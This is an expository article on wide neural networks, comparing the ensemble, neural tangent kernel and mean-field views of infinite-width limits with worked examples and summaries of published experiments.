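# Wide Neural Networks as Ensembles, and the Neural Tangent Kernel and Mean-Field Limits of Infinite Width

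## Width, random initialisation and ensembles

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called parameters, that are fitted to examples during training. It is made of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function φ, to the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The width of a network, n, is the number of neurons in a hidden layer; its depth, L, is the number of layers. Practical widths run to thousands. The language models trained in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) are small by current standards, but they have between 1,792 and 7,168 neurons in the hidden layer of each feed-forward block.

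Thousands of neurons that all change at once are hard to analyse, so theorists often let the width n go to infinity. Sums over neurons then converge to averages, and a few averages can replace the long list of individual weights. Theorists can take this limit in more than one way, and the choice changes how the resulting network learns.

Most of the argument already shows up in a network with one hidden layer and a single number as output:

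f(x) = s × Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to n.

Here x is the input, a list of numbers. Neuron i has input weights wᵢ, output weight vᵢ and weighted sum wᵢ·x. In numerical examples, φ is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The factor s is a constant that depends only on the width n. The network has kernel scaling when s = 1/√n and mean-field scaling when s = 1/n. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (2020) traces the long literatures on these two choices to separate groups of papers from 2018 onwards.

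### Training, and why the seed matters

Training starts from D examples, each an input xⱼ with a target yⱼ. The residual rⱼ = f(xⱼ) − yⱼ is the prediction minus the target, and the usual loss is half the sum of the squared residuals. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it fastest. For the output weight of neuron i, the step is

change in vᵢ = −η s Σⱼ rⱼ φ(wᵢ·xⱼ),

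where η is the learning rate. The step for wᵢ has a similar form. Apart from the residuals, everything on the right-hand side belongs to neuron i, so the other neurons affect its training only through the network's total output.

If all the weights started equal, the neurons in each layer would receive identical updates and stay copies of each other. Programs therefore draw the starting weights at random, using a generator initialised with a number called the seed.

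Training a network from two random seeds usually gives two different functions, even when both fit the training data perfectly. A toy model with two weights, f(x) = a x₁ + b x₂, shows why. Suppose its only training example is the input (1, 1) with target 2. Any pair with a + b = 2 fits, and gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts because the two inputs are equal. Starting from (0, 0), it reaches (1, 1), and starting from (3, 0), it reaches (2.5, −0.5). Both models fit the example exactly, but at the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.5. The data determine a + b, while a − b keeps its starting value. Large networks have far more parameters than they need to fit their data, so their trained functions can differ in far more ways.

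*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained four small three-layer networks separately on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The networks disagreed substantially in their predictions, and their weights had little in common. The disagreement is more informative, because swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the function. On the data sets in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), randomness in training contributed more to the uncertainty of predictions than drawing a fresh sample of training data did. In practice, the random seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training data. Kim and colleagues found that varying either one alone gives most of the gain from averaging several networks. "Initialisation variance" will mean how much a trained network's prediction varies when only the starting weights change.

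### The untrained network under the two scales

Before any training, the effect of the scale s is a short calculation. Draw each vᵢ independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and draw each wᵢ independently from one Gaussian distribution. At a fixed input x, the terms vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x) are n independent random numbers with mean 0 and a common variance

q(x) = E[φ(w·x)²],

where E stands for the average over the random weights. Variances of independent numbers add, so the sum has variance n q(x). Multiplying by s multiplies the variance by s². The output therefore has variance q(x) under kernel scaling, whatever the width, and q(x)/n under mean-field scaling.

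For ReLU, an input of length 1 and standard Gaussian weights, q(x) is 1/2. Under kernel scaling, the standard deviation of an untrained network's output is 0.71 at both width 100 and width 10,000. Under mean-field scaling, it falls from 0.071 at width 100 to 0.0071 at width 10,000, and in the infinite-width limit every untrained network outputs 0.

The central limit theorem adds the shape of the distribution. A sum of many independent random numbers with finite variance, divided by √n, approaches a Gaussian. Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, applied this to networks with one hidden layer in the 1990s. The standard conditions, as *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) restates them, are independent output weights with variance c/n for some constant c, and a bounded activation function. ReLU is not bounded, but what the theorem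 needs is a finite variance for each term, and Gaussian input weights guarantee that for ReLU too. (Putting 1/n into the variance of the output weights, as Neal did, gives the same untrained network as putting 1/√n in front of the sum.)

Neal's result covers several inputs at once. The outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, with covariance

K(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)].

A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and if its mean is zero, K determines it completely. Neal showed that the limit exists. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams then calculated the covariance in closed form for certain activation functions. In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) extended the argument to networks of any depth, one layer at a time.

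A drawback of the Gaussian limit is that each output weight goes to zero, so hidden units are "individually of no importance", as Neal (2022) pointed out in the talk *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*. If the output weights come from a distribution with very heavy tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, instead of a Gaussian, a few neurons keep a noticeable effect at any width and the limit is no longer Gaussian.

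The scale s also determines how much each neuron must change during training. Suppose training must change f(x) by 1, and every neuron's term vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x) shifts by the same amount δ in the required direction. The output then changes by s × n × δ. Kernel scaling therefore requires δ = 1/√n, which is 0.01 at width 10,000, while mean-field scaling requires δ = 1 at any width. Mean-field scaling also makes training steps too small by a factor of n, so the definition of that limit includes a learning rate proportional to n to compensate.

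In a very wide network with kernel scaling, the hidden layer's weights hardly change during training, and a linear approximation around the starting weights describes training well. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. Under mean-field scaling, the weights of individual neurons change substantially, and the hidden layer's representation of the inputs can change too, which is called feature learning. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) stresses that the linear approximation holds only under a specific scaling of the weights, not for wide networks in general.

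### Ensembles, bias and variance

An ensemble is a set of M networks, trained separately from different random starts, whose outputs are averaged. To see what averaging can achieve, fix an input with target y and treat the prediction f as random, because the seed is random. The expected squared error splits in two:

E[(f − y)²] = (E[f] − y)² + Var(f).

The first part is the squared bias, which is the squared difference between the average prediction and the target. The second is the variance, which measures how much individual predictions vary around their average. If the target is 10 and the networks' predictions have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2, the expected squared error is 1 + 4 = 5.

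Averaging M networks leaves the bias where it was, since the average of M predictions has the same expected value as one of them. The variance is another matter. Let each prediction have variance σ² and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum contains M terms σ² and M(M − 1) terms ρσ², and dividing by M² gives

Var(average) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M.

With M = 10, the variance falls to 0.1σ² if ρ = 0 but only to 0.55σ² if ρ = 0.5. In the example above, the expected error drops from 5 to 1.4 in the uncorrelated case and to 3.2 in the correlated one. Adding more networks brings the uncorrelated ensemble's error towards its bias of 1, but the correlated ensemble's error cannot fall below 3.

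The size of ρ depends on what is treated as random. The statistics textbook chapter *Random Forests*, which derives the same formula for averages of decision trees, notes that the covariance between two separately grown trees is zero when the training data are held fixed. Likewise, if only the networks' seeds vary and the seeds are independent, ρ is 0 and initialisation variance falls as 1/M. If the training set is also treated as random, the members become correlated because they are all trained on the same sample.

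Bias is the harder limit on an ensemble of small networks, because adding members does not remove it. This finite-width bias is the gap between the average of many narrow networks and the infinitely wide network. Suppose the input is a single number z and the target is 1 at both training points, z = 1 and z = −1. A network with one ReLU neuron, v φ(wz), is zero on one side of the origin, so at best it fits one example and outputs 0 at the other. By symmetry, half of the successful seeds fit each example, so the average of many such networks is at most about 1/2 at both points. A single network with two neurons, whose weights w have opposite signs, fits both examples exactly.

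The outputs of a wide network's parts add up like those of an ensemble's members, but the parts train together. *DICE* (2021), a paper on making ensemble members more diverse, quotes an old question from the ensemble literature about why members should be trained separately when the covariance between them affects the error. In the two-neuron network, joint training helps because once one neuron has fitted the right-hand example, the only remaining residual is on the left-hand one. Joint training also couples the parts, so we cannot assume ρ = 0 between them.

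### Kernels and kernel regression

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ k(x, xⱼ),

and picks the coefficients cⱼ so that the prediction is right at every training input. With D examples, that means solving D linear equations. Unlike the training of a network, the calculation involves no random start and no gradual search.

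Neal's covariance K is a kernel, and it will do for an example. For ReLU and inputs of length 1 it depends only on the angle between the inputs. It is 0.5 for identical inputs, 0.378 at 45 degrees, 0.159 at a right angle and 0 for opposite inputs. Take two training inputs at a right angle, (1, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target 2. The coefficients must satisfy

0.5 c₁ + 0.159 c₂ = 1 and 0.159 c₁ + 0.5 c₂ = 2,

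which gives c₁ ≈ 0.81 and c₂ ≈ 3.74. The input halfway between them has similarity 0.378 to each, so the prediction there is 0.378 × (0.81 + 3.74) ≈ 1.72. If the target of the second example changes, the coefficients change but the similarities stay as they were. With a fixed kernel, nothing in the data can alter which inputs count as alike.

The lecture slides *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining* (Neal, 2012) give a probabilistic interpretation of the same arithmetic. If we draw random functions from the Gaussian process with covariance K and keep only those that pass through the training points, their average is the kernel regression prediction, here 1.72. Their variance at the halfway input is about 0.07, down from 0.5 before the two examples were included, so some disagreement remains even at infinite width. A different kernel, the neural tangent kernel, describes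 a network trained in all its layers. It comes from the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters.

### Four views of a wide network

One view treats a wide network as an ensemble, an average over many nearly independent submodels (single neurons or groups of them), so that extra width mostly reduces variance. A rival view treats a wide network as kernel regression with a fixed kernel, so that a calculation determined before training starts could replace the training. In the mean-field view, neurons also become independent as the width n grows, but they interact through the network's output and continue to learn features. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) presents the kernel and mean-field regimes as complementary descriptions. This is fair as mathematics, since they belong to different scalings, but it does not settle which better describes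 a given trained network. A fourth view is that real networks, with finite width and many layers, depart from all of these limits in ways that matter.

The views part company on four points that experiments can test:

- how fast the randomness from initialisation shrinks as the width grows;
- whether many small networks can replace one wide network;
- whether a fixed kernel can match a trained network;
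- how close networks of practical size come to their infinite-width limits.

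## The case that a wide network averages many nearly independent parts

The ensemble view starts from the fact that the output of a network is a sum, and the terms of a sum can go into groups in any way. Take the network with one hidden layer and kernel scaling, and divide its n neurons into K groups of equal size. (K is a plain number here, unlike the covariance K(x, x′).) Give group k the output

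gₖ(x) = (1/√(n/K)) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with i running over the neurons of group k.

Each group is then itself a network of width n/K with kernel scaling, and the whole network is

f(x) = (1/√K) Σₖ gₖ(x).

A network of width 10,000 can be written as 100 networks of width 100, added up and divided by 10. This only regroups the sum, and whether the groups act as nearly independent parts depends on what training does to them.

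Before training, the groups are independent, because every weight is a separate random draw and no weight belongs to two groups. During training, gradient descent changes each parameter θ of group k by

−η (1/√K) Σⱼ rⱼ ∂gₖ(xⱼ)/∂θ.

This is the step the group would take if it were trained as its own network, except that it is scaled by 1/√K and uses the whole network's residuals rⱼ. Like single neurons, the groups affect one another only through these residuals.

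The earlier calculation for single neurons also applies to groups. To change f(x) by 1, training must move the average group's output by 1/√K, which is 0.1 with 100 groups. In the ReLU example, a group's untrained output has a standard deviation of 0.71, so this shift is about a seventh of its typical starting size. The network can fit the task even though no group does so alone, because the 100 small shifts all go in the same direction and together change f(x) by 100 × 0.1/10 = 1.

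The same arithmetic limits how much two groups can affect each other. Replacing one group with a fresh random draw changes f and the residuals by an amount of order 1/√K. Any other group moves by only about 1/√K, so its movement changes by an amount of order 1/K, which is about 0.01 with 100 groups.

Any two groups are nearly independent, but training fixes the sum of all of them. For example, suppose there is one training example with target 1, and four groups start with outputs 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and −1.2. Their sum is −0.4, so f, which is half the sum, starts at −0.2 and has to rise by 1.2. If all groups respond equally to the residual, each one rises by 0.6, and they finish at 1.5, 0.2, 0.9 and −0.6. The sum is now 2 and f is exactly 1, but the differences between the groups are the same as at the random start.

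For K groups, this rule subtracts the average starting value from every group and then adds the same constant to each. Two groups that started out uncorrelated end up with a correlation of −1/(K − 1) at the training input. With 100 groups that is about −0.01, which is negligible for any one pair, but the correlations across all 4,950 pairs together cancel the initialisation variance of f at that input completely. The cancellation is weaker at inputs unlike the training examples, so some of the variance remains there.

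### Joint training is not ensemble training

In an ensemble, each network has its own residual and trains until that residual is zero. The four groups above would all finish at 1 if trained as four separate networks, but none of them does when they are trained jointly.

A standard identity makes the difference exact. For squared error, the error of an average equals the average error of its members minus their average squared deviation from the mean prediction. Multiplying the four group outputs by √K = 2 makes f their plain average and gives 3.0, 0.4, 1.8 and −1.2. Their average squared error against the target and their average squared deviation from the mean are both 2.46, so the jointly trained sum f has zero error even though each group alone predicts the target poorly.

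This matters outside the toy example. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, compared the two training methods on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Five copies of ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, reached 68.10% accuracy when trained separately and 62.74% when trained on the loss of their averaged output. Separate training was more accurate for all eight types of network they tried, by 4 to 14 percentage points. They attribute the gap to what they call learner collusion, in which jointly trained members learn to shift their predictions in opposite directions. The shifts cancel on the training data, but the apparent diversity does not carry over to new data.

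Later work has complicated the explanation. *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (2026) found that joint training can also fail as optimisation, because minimising the joint loss directly gave a worse joint loss on the training data than minimising a compromise between the joint and separate objectives. By contrast, *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) describes a speech decoder for brain recordings that was trained on outputs averaged over several trials, and the diversity it learned under this joint loss did generalise. Why joint training works across trials but fails across ensemble members is an open question.

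This does not refute the grouping argument, because the deviations have a different origin. In the four-group example they are left over from initialisation and training does not change them, whereas colluding members develop theirs during training. The members in the ImageNet experiments were also few and powerful. Still, evidence about ensembles does not automatically apply to a wide network. The section "Whether many small networks can replace one wide network" compares the two directly.

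### What it takes for the parts to be weak

The groups can be as small as single neurons. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2022), in *Transition to Linearity of Wide Neural Networks is an Emerging Property*, treat a network as an assembly of n submodels,

f = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ gᵢ,

where each vᵢ is 1 or −1 and each gᵢ is a function with parameters of its own. They make two assumptions. One is that no submodel dominates: the median of the output sizes |gᵢ| is at least a fixed fraction of the largest, however many submodels there are. The other is smoothness: if the parameters of a submodel move by a distance t, its gradient changes by at most βt.

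Moving the parameters away from their starting values changes f by a linear part, which the gradient at the start determines, plus a nonlinear remainder. If all the parameters together move by a distance of at most R, the theorem states that

|nonlinear part| ≤ βR²/(2√n).

The submodels share no parameters, so the nonlinear part of f is the sum of the submodels' nonlinear parts, divided by √n. Submodel i contributes at most βdᵢ²/2 to this sum, where dᵢ is the distance its parameters move. The squared distances dᵢ² add up to at most R² however many submodels there are, so the nonlinear part of f has magnitude at most βR²/(2√n), which shrinks as n grows.

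With β = R = 1, the bound is 0.05 at width 100 and 0.005 at width 10,000. The linear part does not shrink this way, because the length of the gradient of f stays roughly the same as n grows, so a movement of length 1 can still change the output by an amount of order 1. At width 10,000, the network is therefore close to a linear function of its parameters throughout that neighbourhood, even though every neuron is nonlinear.

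The proof doesn't use the assumption that no submodel dominates, but the assumption matters for the divisor, because √n keeps the output at a stable size only if the submodels are comparable. If one submodel had weight √n instead of 1, its weight would cancel the divisor, and the bound would stay at 0.5 at every width. Heavy-tailed output weights break the Gaussian limit of the untrained network for much the same reason. With Gaussian weights, the bound still shrinks as width grows, but more slowly. The largest of n Gaussian draws is, with high probability, below log n, so the bound grows by a factor of log n, to 0.23 at width 100 and 0.046 at width 10,000.

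The theorem requires submodels with second derivatives. ReLU has a kink, so the running example meets this requirement only if a smooth activation function replaces ReLU. The theorem also requires R to stay fixed as n grows. For this, Liu and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that, under kernel scaling, the whole path of gradient descent stays within a fixed distance of its starting point. Near-linearity also keeps the neural tangent kernel almost constant, which is discussed in "The case that a very wide network is a kernel method".

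Liu and colleagues distinguish their assembly from the classical methods of combining models. Bagging trains each model independently and averages their predictions. Boosting trains weak models one at a time and weights each by its performance. In a neural network, individual neurons are never evaluated against the training data. The theorem supports a picture of many weak parts, none of which matters much, rather than many competent predictors whose predictions are combined.

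### Parts that share weights

The division into parts at the start of this section no longer works when a network has more than one hidden layer. Every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next, so two neurons in an upper layer depend on the same weights below them. One could object that these neurons cannot be independent, since an update to those weights that helps one neuron also changes the other.

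Liu and colleagues answer it with a geometric argument. Each neuron in a layer has its own incoming weights, a random vector with one entry for each neuron in the layer below. The gradient of a neuron with respect to the shared weights is this vector multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every neuron in the layer. Independent random vectors in a high dimension n are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000. Liu and colleagues prove that multiplying by the common matrix keeps the vectors almost perpendicular in the infinite-width limit.

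If the gradients of two neurons are perpendicular, a step along one gradient leaves the other neuron's output unchanged to first order, even though both neurons depend on the same weights. We can then rotate the axes of the parameter space so that each neuron depends on one direction of its own. The budget argument applies again, and the nonlinear part is at most of order log n/√n.

The proof sends the layers to infinite width one after another, starting from the bottom, and it requires a smooth activation function that never takes the same value twice, such as tanh. The numerical check from 2022 was small, using four-layer networks trained on 20 pictures of airplanes and birds. The average cosine between neuron gradients fell steadily towards zero as the layers became wider. Networks of finite width keep some correlation between neurons, and depth affects it, as explained in "The case that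 finite width matters".

Models that share nearly all their weights by design provide a more demanding test. Velikanov, Kail and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded Ensembles*, studied sets of M models built on one reference network. Each member multiplies the neurons' signals by its own small set of numbers, called modulations, and shares everything else. BatchEnsemble, a popular method of this kind, modulates each neuron's input and output.

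A simple case shows what decides whether the members are independent. Suppose only the last hidden layer has modulations, so that member α outputs

f_α(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ u_αᵢ vᵢ φᵢ(x),

where φᵢ(x) is the output of neuron i, the same for all members. Draw every modulation u_αᵢ independently with mean p and variance 1 − p². The average of u_αᵢ² is then 1, while the average of the product of two members' modulations is p². The untrained outputs of two members therefore have correlation p². If p is 1, all members are identical. If p is 0, they are uncorrelated, despite sharing every other weight.

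Velikanov and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training in the infinite-width limit. If the modulations of the last layer have mean zero, the members' outputs are independent at the start, and the update that one member causes in the shared weights does not affect another's output. In this independent regime, the members behave exactly like separately trained networks. If the mean is not zero and the activation function is ReLU or similar, the members remain coupled and act as slight variations on a single model, which is the collective regime. Ordinary dropout masks, which multiply each neuron by 0 or 1, have a positive mean and produce the collective regime, while masks that take the values −1, 0 and 1 symmetrically produce the independent one.

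The output weights of an ordinary network also have mean zero, so groups of neurons in its last layer start out uncorrelated for the same reason, even though they share all the layers below. The objection therefore fails in principle, because parts that share weights can still be independent if the network is wide and their private weights are random with mean zero.

In practice, a network has room for fewer independent members. In 2022, Velikanov and colleagues varied p in small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found a sharp transition near 0.6. The members behaved as separate models below this value and as one model above it. In the independent regime, accuracy rose up to seven members and then declined, because members of a finite-width network interfere with each other. The best number of members grew with the width of the shared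 network, and the overlap between the members' gradients fell in proportion to 1/width.

More recent results look like the collective regime. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* compared BatchEnsemble with an ensemble of separately trained networks on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18. Accuracy was 94.1% for a single network, 93.8% for BatchEnsemble and 95.2% for the separately trained ensemble. Measured disagreement between members was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for the separately trained ensemble. On MNIST, the BatchEnsemble members had almost identical weights. The original BatchEnsemble work had better results with larger networks and longer training, so width may be part of the reason for the difference, but a network of standard size did not separate into independent members by itself.

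### Do trained networks contain such parts?

The arguments so far cover networks with random starting weights and training that keeps the weights near those values. Experiments are needed to tell whether a network still consists of nearly independent parts after ordinary training.

Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018), in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, looked for these parts directly. They trained networks with 10 hidden layers of 100 neurons until the networks classified every training example correctly, and then divided the last layer into sub-networks. Each sub-network could use only a random half of the layer's neurons and had to classify every training example correctly by itself. The output weights of all the sub-networks had to add up to those of the full network. To search for weights that met these conditions, they used a linear program, a standard method for satisfying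 many linear conditions at once.

On a simulated problem with 400 noisy training points, it found eight such sub-networks. Their test accuracies ranged from 79% to 82%, against 85% for the full network, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.6. If their predictions had the same correlation, averaging all eight would leave 65% of the variance of a single sub-network, by the formula for averages. Correlations were also low on real data, about 0.25 on a data set of tic-tac-toe positions. On a set of Australian credit records, however, the best of ten sub-networks was 6% more accurate than the full network.

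The paper is known for its 116 data sets, which Olson and colleagues used to test accuracy. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, beat the plain network on 72 of them and was 2.4 percentage points more accurate on average across all 116. When the network used dropout, the average gap was 1.5 points. Olson and colleagues ran the decomposition only on two-class problems with at least 500 observations and perfect training accuracy.

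This is weaker evidence for the ensemble view than it seems. The search required sub-networks that fit the data, so finding them shows that such a division exists, but not that the network trained as an ensemble. The program could also give a neuron a large positive weight in one sub-network and a large negative weight in another, as long as the total was correct. And the grouping argument under kernel scaling predicts parts that do not fit the task alone, which is the opposite of what the search required.

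*Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) reports a cleaner test, because it left the trained weights unchanged. Doimo and colleagues picked neurons at random from the last hidden layer, set the others to zero and measured the network's accuracy without retraining. Above a certain size, a random group of neurons did about as well as a complete network whose last layer had that width. A linear map could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly from the group's outputs, and the errors looked like independent noise. Doimo and colleagues call such groups clones.

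| Data set | Network | Width of last layer | Neurons in the smallest clone | Clones in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, odd or even | fully connected, 5 layers | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-28 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28 | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | up to 8,192 | none found | none |

This is the best evidence that a trained network can average over parts that each carry the full information. Beyond the critical size, the network's test error exceeded that of a large ensemble by an amount that fell as 1/√width, as the standard deviation of an average of independent measurements does. The reconstruction test is stronger evidence than this exponent, which would be weak evidence alone because the variance of such an average falls as 1/width, and earlier experiments on the same MNIST task without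 weight decay had found an error that fell as 1/width.

However, clones appeared only after the network had reached zero training error. On CIFAR-10, the full network reached it at about epoch 160, and the clones formed by about epoch 180. Clones also required weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero during training. Without it, random groups stayed correlated. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network did not produce clones. On ImageNet, even the widest network misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of its last layer could not reconstruct the rest.

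Later work makes the ImageNet result look less absolute. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took networks already trained on ImageNet and fitted a new linear classifier for other tasks to a random part of the last hidden layer. For CIFAR-10, 20% of the neurons of a ResNet50 came within 5% of the accuracy of the full layer. The redundancy depended on the task. To keep 90% of the full accuracy, they could discard 90% of the neurons for CIFAR-10 but only 20% for a set of 102 kinds of flowers. The redundancy shrank when they made the layer narrower and retrained the network. Text models spread information in a similar way. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) shortened the lists of numbers that represent a text in such models, and keeping the first numbers or a random selection made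 no material difference. So a layer seems to hold several copies of what an easy task requires, but perhaps less than one full copy of what a hard task requires.

Redundancy is not the same as independence, and here recent work points away from the ensemble view. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, review many experiments in which neurons of one layer gather into a few groups with similar outputs. They call this condensation. It occurs when the weights move far during training, and not in the kernel regime. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet it was clear in the last convolutional layer and much weaker in the first. For ReLU, two neurons whose weight vectors point in the same direction are equivalent to a single neuron, since

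a₁ φ(c w·x) + a₂ φ(w·x) = (a₁c + a₂) φ(w·x) for any positive c.

Fully condensed neurons are therefore exact copies, with a correlation of 1. Averaging them doesn't reduce variance, and the wide layer works like a narrow one. Doimo's clones are a milder case because the neurons in each group share information but keep independent noise. Xu, Zhang and Zhou also caution that condensation is a tendency that training settings can strengthen or suppress, and that merging similar neurons can damage a network that has not fully condensed.

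Weight decay, which Doimo and colleagues found necessary for clones, can also push a network out of the regime where the grouping argument holds. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, started a ReLU network with 200 neurons in the kernel regime and trained it on four data points. At first, as the theory predicts, it fitted the data quickly, reaching its lowest training loss at epoch 447, while the directions of its neurons stayed widely scattered. Weight decay then slowly shrank the neurons until their sizes levelled off at about epoch 16,000. By epoch 80,000 the active neurons had collapsed into tight groups around a few directions, and the error on new inputs had fallen, long after the network fitted the training data. The target function needed only two neurons. In a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, strong weight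 decay likewise aligned the weight vectors in the first layer and raised accuracy on combinations missing from the training data.

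## The case that a very wide network is a kernel method: the neural tangent kernel

Liu and colleagues proved that a wide network with kernel scaling is nearly linear in its parameters around their starting values. Gradient descent on a model that is linear in its parameters gives the same predictions as a kernel method whose kernel is fixed before training starts. The kernel view applies this result to the whole of training. If the view is right, the random starting parameters, the training data and a set of linear equations determine all of a very wide network's predictions.

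### From gradient descent to a kernel

Take any network f with parameters θ₁ to θ_P. With the loss used so far, half the sum of the squared residuals, one step of gradient descent changes parameter θₚ by

−η Σⱼ rⱼ ∂f(xⱼ)/∂θₚ.

If the step is small, the output at an input x changes by the sum, over all parameters, of each parameter's change times ∂f(x)/∂θₚ. Collecting the terms that belong to each training example gives

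change in f(x) = −η Σⱼ Θ(x, xⱼ) rⱼ, with Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ × ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ.

Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. If Θ(x, xⱼ) is large, the parameters that affect the output at xⱼ affect the output at x in the same direction, so correcting the error at xⱼ also moves the prediction at x.

The equation holds for small steps in any network, whatever its width, at any point in training, and by itself it only restates gradient descent. But Θ depends on the parameters, so in general it is random at initialization and changes during training.

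For one hidden layer with kernel scaling, the derivative of f(x) with respect to vᵢ is φ(wᵢ·x)/√n. The derivative with respect to wᵢ is vᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) x/√n, where φ′ is the slope of φ. The kernel is therefore

Θ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′) + (x·x′) (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x) φ′(wᵢ·x′).

The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the input weights. At initialization both are averages over n independent neurons, so as n grows the first converges to Neal's covariance K(x, x′) of the untrained network, and the second to x·x′ times the average of φ′(w·x) φ′(w·x′). For ReLU the slope φ′ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 otherwise, so this average is the share of neurons that are active on both inputs, which is 1/2 minus the angle between the inputs divided by 360°.

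If two inputs have length 1 and are 60° apart, the kernel of each input with itself is Θ = 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1, because K is 0.5 and half the neurons are active. Between the two inputs, K is 0.304, x·x′ is 0.5 and a third of the neurons are active on both, so Θ = 0.304 + 0.5 × 0.333 ≈ 0.471. In a finite network, the kernel is random and varies around these values. With Gaussian weights, the standard deviation of the diagonal entry is √(3/n), which is 0.17 at width 100 and 0.017 at width 10,000.

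### Two theorems and a recursion

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved two theorems about it for fully connected networks of any depth. They initialize each weight independently from a standard Gaussian and divide each layer's sums by the square root of the width of the layer below.

The first theorem covers the start of training. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, Θ converges to a non-random kernel that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. The activation function must be Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded.

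The limit comes from a recursion over layers. Jacot and colleagues write Σ for the covariance of the signals entering a layer. The letter K will do here, to avoid a clash with the summation sign. Leaving out bias terms (trainable constants added to each weighted sum) and scaling the inputs as in the example above, the recursion starts from K₁(x, x′) = Θ₁(x, x′) = x·x′. Each further layer gives

Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = E[φ(u) φ(u′)] and

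Θₗ₊₁(x, x′) = Θₗ(x, x′) × E[φ′(u) φ′(u′)] + Kₗ₊₁(x, x′),

where u and u′ are Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and the covariance that Kₗ assigns to x and x′. The index counts layers of weights, so Θ₂ is the kernel of a network with one hidden layer.

In the second formula, Kₗ₊₁ is the contribution of the newest layer of weights, and the product is the contribution of all the layers below. A change in those lower layers reaches the output through the neurons of the last hidden layer, and each neuron multiplies the change by its slope φ′ and its outgoing weight. The outgoing weights are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms between different neurons average out, leaving the kernel of the smaller network times the average product of slopes.

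For the two inputs 60° apart, one more hidden layer changes the diagonal of Θ from 1 to 1 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The signals from the first hidden layer have a correlation of 0.609, or an angle of about 52.5°, so the off-diagonal entry becomes 0.471 × 0.354 + 0.171 ≈ 0.338. The ratio of the off-diagonal entry to the diagonal falls only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.45.

With very many layers, however, this kernel becomes useless for prediction. In the limit of infinite depth, it gives the same score to every pair of different inputs. The network can still fit its training points, but every new input is equally similar to all of them and so gets the same prediction. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that the predictions of infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks stay informative if the depth grows slowly enough with the number of training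 examples and training stops at a suitable time.

The second theorem of Jacot and colleagues shows that Θ stays at its limiting value over any fixed training period [0, T] as the widths go to infinity, so the kernel at the start describes the whole of training. The theorem applies to gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It requires the activation function to have a bounded slope and a bounded second derivative. It also requires the size of the error signal, added up over the training period, to stay bounded as the network widens. With squared error this total always stays bounded, because the residuals only shrink.

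ReLU has a kink, so it does not meet the smoothness condition. Jacot and colleagues suspected that the condition was needed only for their method of proof, and they used ReLU in their own experiments. Their proofs also take the layers to infinite width one after another. According to the 2022 survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* by Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, Greg Yang and Etai Littwin later extended both results from fully connected networks to a much wider range of architectures, including residual networks (in which signals can skip layers) and transformers, at any fixed training step.

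In 2018 Jacot and colleagues checked the theorems on small problems. They trained networks of width 500 and 10,000 for 200 steps, with ten random initializations at each width. The average kernel was almost the same at both widths, but it varied more between initializations at width 500. The kernel also grew noticeably during training at width 500, while it hardly changed at width 10,000.

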